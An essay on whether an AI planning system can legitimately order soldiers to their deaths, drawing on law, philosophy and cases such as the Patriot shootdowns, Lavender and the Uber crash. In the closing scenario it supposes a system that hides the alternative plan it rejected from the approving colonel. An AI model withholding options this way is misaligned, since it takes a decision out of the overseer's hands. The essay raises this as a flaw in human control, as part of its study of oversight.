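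At the bridge, the pause would be a lie about something that matters, since soldiers may take reluctance as a sign that their commander has looked for another way. If the army fakes the pause, the twelve risk their lives partly on false evidence. They would have a complaint against the army even if the order was right and the pause made them braver.

Comforting lies told afterwards are easier to forgive. Few people would condemn a nurse who told a dying soldier that the machine was sorry. But an army could not make this a policy, since the next soldiers would find out. MacKenzie holds that a social practice is sound only if people can take part in it with a clear understanding of what they are doing. She thinks that offering condolences requires only proper behavior, so a guest who is secretly delighted by a death can still do everything required at the funeral. A machine could therefore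 offer condolences honestly, telling the parents how their son died and what the twelve achieved without pretending to feel anything. A machine's display of grief would fail MacKenzie's test, because it would comfort only people who wrongly believed the machine was grieving.

If soldiers are owed grief at all, they are owed a commander who actually feels it, whether or not she shows it. A good officer may hide her grief from the people she is sending to the bridge, because seeing it would frighten them.

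People can care a great deal about what lies behind a gesture. In 2004 the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, admitted that he had not personally signed the letters of condolence to the families of more than a thousand dead troops, after reports that a machine had been reproducing his signature. Some of the families were outraged, and he promised to sign every letter himself from then on. Signing a letter takes a few seconds and proves almost nothing about grief, but the families wanted him to take that time for their child.

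Many scholars believe that Abraham Lincoln's secretary John Hay wrote the 1864 letter to Lydia Bixby, a widow who was thought to have lost five sons in the Civil War. Lincoln could still have meant every word. Similarly, a general who felt sorrow would not be deceiving anyone about it if she used a language model to draft her condolence letters. But if the model had also given the order that led to the deaths, there would be no commander who meant what the letter said.

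The lieutenant who passed on the machine's order might well grieve for the twelve, and she could write to the families in her own name. But if she had no real chance to overrule the machine, she was more like a passenger in Williams's lorry than its driver.

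## Whether a human superior can answer for a machine's orders

A colonel with the power to stop the machine's order would be closer to the lorry's driver. Armies already favour a similar arrangement for weapons, which suggests a compromise for command in which the machine works out what the soldiers should do, and a human officer approves the order, answers for it and regrets the losses it causes. The twelve would get the machine's skill and a commander who can grieve. They would owe obedience to the colonel, so nobody would have to settle whether a machine without regret can have a right to command.

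All of this depends on the colonel actually deciding. If she approves whatever appears on her screen, the machine commands the twelve, and she has only agreed to regret the results.

### What the law makes commanders answer for

Under Article 28 of the *Rome Statute*, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, command responsibility makes a military commander criminally responsible for crimes that forces under her effective control commit because she failed to control them properly. This applies only if she knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to do everything reasonable within her power to prevent or punish them. The test for civilian superiors, such as ministers, is harder for a prosecutor to meet. They must have known of the crimes or "consciously disregarded" information that clearly pointed to them, according to the wording reproduced in CJAD's *Superior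 / subordinate relationship (military)*. A commander who orders a crime is liable more directly, as ICRC's *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act* explains.

None of this applies to the order to hold the bridge, which is lawful, so there is no crime for anyone to answer for. Fighters can commit war crimes against people on their own side. In 2017, the International Criminal Court's appeal judges ruled in the case of the Congolese militia leader Bosco Ntaganda that these could include the rape of child soldiers by members of the same militia. But wasting soldiers' lives through bad judgement is not a war crime. A court martial might try an American officer for dereliction of duty, but the soldiers' families could not sue the government, because the Supreme Court ruled out most such claims in *Feres v. United States* (1950).

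Suppose instead that the twelve shot their prisoners on the machine's orders. They would have committed a crime, and the colonel could be liable for failing to stop them. If an autonomous aircraft killed the prisoners, as in Sparrow's example of a responsibility gap, no human subordinate would have committed the crime, and the court can try only human beings. Article 28 is therefore easier to apply when a machine orders people to kill than when it does the killing itself.

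The colonel might still escape conviction by arguing that she could have done very little in ninety seconds. Her defence lawyer could cite the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba. The appeal judges acquitted him in 2018, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered how hard it was for him to investigate his troops while they were in another country.

### American rules and the UN talks

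American doctrine lets commanders delegate authority but not responsibility. Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) gives the example of a captain who is asleep in her cabin when her ship collides with another through negligence. The navy removes her from command even though she wasn't steering. Under US Navy Regulations, a commanding officer who delegates the details remains responsible for the safety and well-being of everyone in the command. Army policy makes commanders responsible for everything their units do or fail to do. Unlike most of the law of war, these rules protect a commander's own people.

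But they assume that the subordinate is a person. A major who makes a decision the colonel has delegated holds a rank and can face a court martial. American military law punishes soldiers who disobey a superior officer, and a planning system isn't an officer. If the twelve ignored a plan that no human had adopted, it is hard to see whose order they would have disobeyed. The machine's plan would probably become a legal order only when the colonel approved it, so the compromise is close to what American law would already require.

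The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. The version that took effect in January 2023 requires designers to make sure that the people using a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a human to approve every attack. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update within ninety days, by 3 September, so the 2023 wording may no longer be in force. Under the memorandum, commanders remain accountable at every level. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary in June, worried that a rushed update could endanger American troops. A Senate committee has drafted a bill that would make the human judgment requirement law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

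The directive covers a drone that chooses its own targets, but apparently not software that chooses which soldiers will hold a bridge. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that selects targets should itself count as a weapon system, but that change would still not cover software that assigns soldiers to a position.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons have the same limit. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members, met in Geneva in November 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports that 98 states favoured binding rules halfway through the conference. But the convention works by consensus, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames American and Russian opposition for the failure to agree to negotiate a treaty. Bot Mutiny's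 *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), summarising the Guardian's account, reports that the delegates settled for a weaker mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might impose no legal obligations.

| Rule | What it concerns | Does it cover the order to the twelve? |
|---|---|---|
| Rome Statute, Article 28 | Crimes by a commander's forces | Only if they commit a crime |
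| Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Apparently not |
| Proposed UN instrument | Autonomous weapons | No |
| US rules on delegation | Everything a command does | Yes, but they assume human subordinates |

The U.S. Army could face more formal checks before letting a machine choose an enemy tank to destroy than before letting it choose twelve American soldiers to sacrifice.

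### Taking responsibility for someone else's decision

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that there need be no responsibility gap when autonomous weapons do harm. In his view, people who believe in the gap wrongly assume that commanders have no control over whether the weapons do harm. He defends the more general idea that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. An officer decides whether to send out a platoon, even though she doesn't control when each soldier fires. The colonel has at least that much control over the machine, since its plan isn't carried out until she approves it.

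This seems right, but it may not make her responsible for what the families care about. Someone who signs a contract without reading it is bound by it and can be blamed for not reading it, but hasn't chosen its terms. Similarly, if the colonel approves the plan without understanding it, she is responsible for sending twelve people to their deaths without knowing why, but she hasn't judged that the bridge was worth their lives.

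In a 2012 essay on Williams's lorry driver, David Enoch distinguished being responsible from taking responsibility. The driver isn't responsible for the child's death, but he ought to take responsibility for it, and by doing so he becomes answerable to the family. Enoch thinks people can do this for things at the edge of their agency, such as accidents they caused or what their children have done. The colonel could likewise take responsibility for a plan she could not have improved. A stranger couldn't take responsibility in her place, because he has no connection with the order.

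Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), thinks the driver is answerable whether or not he accepts it. He thinks people must answer for harm they caused if they had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. Kiener then replaces the driver with an AI system. Software engineers, testers, regulators and others helped put the lorry on the road, and he thinks many people would be responsible for the harm rather than nobody. By the same reasoning, the colonel, the system's designers and the general who chose it might all owe the families an answer. The families could then spend years being sent from one office to another.

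Kiener says a short answer can be enough after an accident. The driver might say that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. But the colonel approved the deaths in advance, and the families will want to know why she thought the order was right. Kiener defines answering as giving one's own reasons for an action, including what seemed good about it. If the colonel says only that the system recommended the order, she explains how it came about but gives no reason to hold the bridge.

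*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), an officer's first-hand account, shows what a better answer might sound like. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong place. Two Rangers were wounded, and one nearly lost his eyesight. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

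He could have blamed the intercepts or the snipers. Like the colonel, he relied on information he couldn't check himself, and nobody would say this made the decision someone else's. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the reports, but he opposes letting it make the decision. To that extent, his account supports the compromise. It also shows that an officer can be fully responsible, and sincerely sorry, for an order that a machine might have got right.

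But Ramos was on the mountain with the people he might hit. He knew the men whose reports he trusted, and he had been making decisions in that battle all night. The colonel may know only what she learns from the system.

### Keeping the moral remainder with humans

Filler defends the compromise most directly. He accepts Walzer's view that a justified killing leaves a moral remainder, and he wants human commanders to bear it. He fears that they will use AI as a "moral car wash", treating a death as something the system certified rather than something they chose. He sees guilt and hesitation as signs that a leader takes responsibility seriously.

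Filler discusses drugs and implants that might suppress remorse in soldiers. If a soldier can no longer recognise the harm he does, hesitate over it or take responsibility for it, Filler thinks he stops being a fully responsible agent. Responsibility then moves up the chain of command, and finally to the state. The same should be true of a machine that never had remorse, since somebody chose to put it in command.

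The colonel would also bear moral responsibility for refusing to use the machine. Filler argues that a commander who prefers a familiar human process, when a less proven but well-constrained AI system would probably spare lives, accepts avoidable deaths for the sake of her own moral safety. If the machine's plans would save a hundred soldiers in a campaign and she refused to use it, she would have to answer for those deaths too.

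Filler argues that commanders exercise control mainly beforehand, by testing a system, limiting what it may do and deciding when to use it. His case doesn't rest on last-second approval, which he thinks may be impractical in a fast battle. Deveraux (2026), in a US Army War College monograph, similarly wants policy to define human judgment throughout an engagement rather than focus on what an operator can do once a weapon is active. This account of control is sensible, but it changes who should feel the regret. If the important decision was a general's choice, six months earlier, to let the system assign rearguards, the moral remainder belongs largely to the general, who has never heard of the twelve. The colonel who pressed the button may be the wrong person to send to their families.

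### Ninety seconds

The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, describes an officer who, at 2:47 in the morning, receives an AI recommendation to strike an enemy target, with a confidence score of 0.94. An allied country supplied the model, and the officer has never met the people who spent sixteen hours studying the target. The officer has ninety seconds to decide, including thirty for the legal adviser. The officer improvises some checks and authorises the strike. It goes as planned, and the officer thinks about it for the next six months.

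The officer is clearly capable of regret and has six months to reflect, but that reflection comes after the decision. The officer is troubled by not knowing what standard applied during those ninety seconds, because Australian doctrine had not set one.

People under time pressure also tend to trust machines too much, which psychologists call automation bias. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported an experiment in which students used a simple flight simulator. Students without a computer aid responded to 97 per cent of certain events on their instruments. Those with a usually reliable aid responded to only 59 per cent of the same events when the aid failed to mention them. The instruments were working, but students with the aid seem to have checked them less.

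During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both of its crew. The system had classified the jet as an enemy missile, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The next month, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy jet and killed its pilot. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the Patriot's operators had learned in training to trust its software. The soldiers could presumably regret killing allies, but this didn't help them recognize the machine's mistake within a minute.

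Approvals can become even quicker when there are many. In 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported that officers in Gaza spent about twenty seconds on each target that a system called Lavender recommended. The Israeli military denied this account and said its systems help human analysts without replacing them. According to The Cove, an army that uses many such recommendations needs a clear procedure for approving them, whichever side is right.

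A hurried approval may give the twelve soldiers very little assurance that an order is sound. Suppose that 5 of every 100 orders the machine proposes would waste lives, and that in ninety seconds the colonel rejects one bad order in twenty and, by mistake, one good order in a hundred. About 4.8 per cent of the orders she approves would still waste lives, almost the same rate as before her review. If she had half an hour and could reject three bad orders in five, the figure would fall to about 2.1 per cent.

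The colonel's approval may mean less as the machine improves. If the machine is right 95 times in 100 and she is right only 80, Raz's pre-emption thesis gives her good reason to approve everything except obvious mistakes. Her superiors would then be asking her both to defer to the machine and to regret its orders as her own.

### The nearest human

The colonel might become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that people who work with automated systems can similarly absorb the blame for failures they had little control over, which protects the system and its makers.

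In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable, and the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators concluded that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, so she was partly to blame. But Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during tests and stopped putting a second person in the car. The company had designed a job that required one person to watch a machine for hours and stay alert enough to catch a rare mistake.

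Filler warns that senior leaders can escape blame by claiming that they knew too little, while their subordinates take it. At the bridge, somebody chose the system, somebody decided that ninety seconds was long enough, and somebody gave the colonel forty other orders to approve that night. Chateigner (2026), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, proposes making named people responsible for particular parts of the process. That would make it harder to leave all the responsibility to the colonel, but Chateigner also concludes from a study of eight past cases that no single safeguard is enough.

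The colonel may well feel responsible anyway. Alexander's *Conscientious Centaurs* (2025) questions the common assumption that autonomous weapons will spare soldiers from moral injury. He compares their operators to a Marine company commander, who can't control what each Marine does in battle but still feels responsible for it. If he is right, the compromise would succeed in producing a human who regrets the machine's orders, but her regret would not show that she had decided anything. An army could hardly claim to respect its officers if it kept a colonel on duty mainly so that somebody would feel guilty.

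The political theorist Elke Schwarz objects to treating responsibility as something an army can assign. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (*Ethics & International Affairs*, 2026), she traces the word to a Latin verb meaning to pledge. For her, being responsible means answering to other people, which requires treating everyone an action affects as a human being instead of a data point. She thinks debates about "responsible AI" have concentrated on whether systems comply with the law, and warns that the word can sound reassuring without anyone explaining what it means.

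On this view, the colonel can't become responsible to the twelve by approving a list of twelve service numbers. One could reply that human generals have always moved pins on maps, and that some still felt answerable to the soldiers the pins stood for. Schwarz's argument works better as a description of what the colonel's approval should involve than as proof that such approval is impossible. Schwarz also urges people to ask whether what they are doing now will lead to more violence. If a machine makes sacrifices easier to order, and a colonel's signature makes them easier to defend, there may be more sacrifices like the one at the bridge.

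Supervising a machine could also make the colonel worse at judging its orders. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to Heller, argues that even if machines don't decide as humans do, they replace people in a role that used to depend on human judgement. Officers learn that judgement partly by planning withdrawals in exercises and getting some wrong. If machines did the planning for ten years, the colonels approving withdrawals might be unable to plan one themselves and might struggle to recognise a bad plan.

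### A choice with nobody to blame

The philosopher John Danaher suggested in 2022 that responsibility gaps, where nobody is to blame for what a machine does, can sometimes be a good thing. Some choices are tragic because every option leaves some moral claim unmet. People who have to make them may suffer badly, and others may blame them whatever they do. Danaher thinks that handing some of these choices to machines could reduce that suffering and blame.

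The bridge is a plausible candidate. Sailors in lifeboats have drawn lots to decide who would die, so that nobody had to choose. A machine that picked the twelve might similarly spare the colonel from choosing, and some families might find its choice easier to accept than learning that she had thought about their son and chosen him.

But everyone in the lifeboat can see that the lots are fair and that the boat is sinking, whereas the twelve soldiers can't tell a wasteful order from a necessary one. Somebody has to investigate afterwards, and an army that had agreed beforehand that nobody was to blame would have less reason to. Danaher's suggestion is more attractive for choosing which twelve stay than for deciding whether anyone has to. The colonel could decide whether anyone has to stay, take responsibility for that decision, and leave the choice of soldiers to chance.

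### The colonel at the bridge

Suppose the system sends the colonel a plan for twelve named soldiers to hold the bridge for forty minutes. It predicts that ten of them will die and, with 94 per cent confidence, that the other four hundred will get away. A clock on her screen counts down from ninety seconds.

The system also evaluated blowing up the bridge immediately and withdrawing everyone together under fire. The predicted toll was fourteen deaths, and the system rejected this plan because its objective is to minimise deaths. Under the first plan, each of the twelve has about an 83 per cent chance of dying, while under the second, each of the 412 has about a 3.4 per cent chance. Some officers, but not all, would accept four more expected deaths to avoid singling out twelve people. If the screen shows only the first plan, the machine has made this choice without the colonel knowing there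 was one to make. The 94 per cent figure doesn't help the colonel judge whether the sacrifice is fair, because it only predicts whether the four hundred will escape.

For her regret to be more than ceremony, she would need to know:

- what the order asks of the twelve, in plain words, and how many of them will probably die;
- what aim the system is pursuing, and who chose it;
- the best plan it rejected, and why;
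- which reports the plan depends on, how old they are, and whether a person has checked them;
- how the system has gone wrong before, especially when it ordered sacrifices.

She would also need to be able to:

- refuse without having to prove that the system is wrong;
- give a workable order of her own instead;
- change the plan, for example by asking for volunteers or letting the twelve leave after thirty minutes;
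- explain the order to the families afterwards in her own words, and have the system corrected or withdrawn.

Nobody could acquire all this in ninety seconds, but a colonel could acquire most of it before the battle. A surgeon can decide in seconds to clamp an artery because she has spent years learning when to do it. A colonel who had trained with the system for months, helped to choose its aim and seen it fail in exercises might need only to compare the two plans and check whether the reports were recent. The Cove proposes procedures that would help, such as requiring a second officer's approval for the riskiest strikes and having the legal adviser ask what the commander would want to know if given ten more seconds. An army could adapt these procedures to the orders its own soldiers receive, perhaps by requiring a second officer's approval for any order likely to kill most of the people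 who receive it.

It would also have to decide what happens if the colonel doesn't respond in time. If silence counts as approval, the machine is in command whenever she is slow, but if it counts as refusal, the four hundred may die because she was still reading. Either rule could be defensible, but whoever chooses it should have to answer for the results.

Refusing must also be a realistic option. If she rejects the plan and the four hundred die, an inquiry will ask why she ignored a system that was 94 per cent confident. If she approves it and the twelve die, she can cite its recommendation. An officer who cares about her career will learn to approve, however much she may grieve afterwards. Her superiors could reduce this pressure by examining her approvals as closely as her refusals.

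A colonel who met all these conditions would be an ordinary commander with an unusually good adviser. The twelve would have a duty to obey her as they would any other competent officer, and her regret would be for something she had done. A colonel who met none of the conditions could still take responsibility in Enoch's sense, and the families might be glad that somebody came to the door. But her regret would be for lending her name to a decision she didn't make. Any duty the twelve had to hold the bridge would have to rest on the machine's record or on the authority of whoever put it in charge, as it would if she weren't there.
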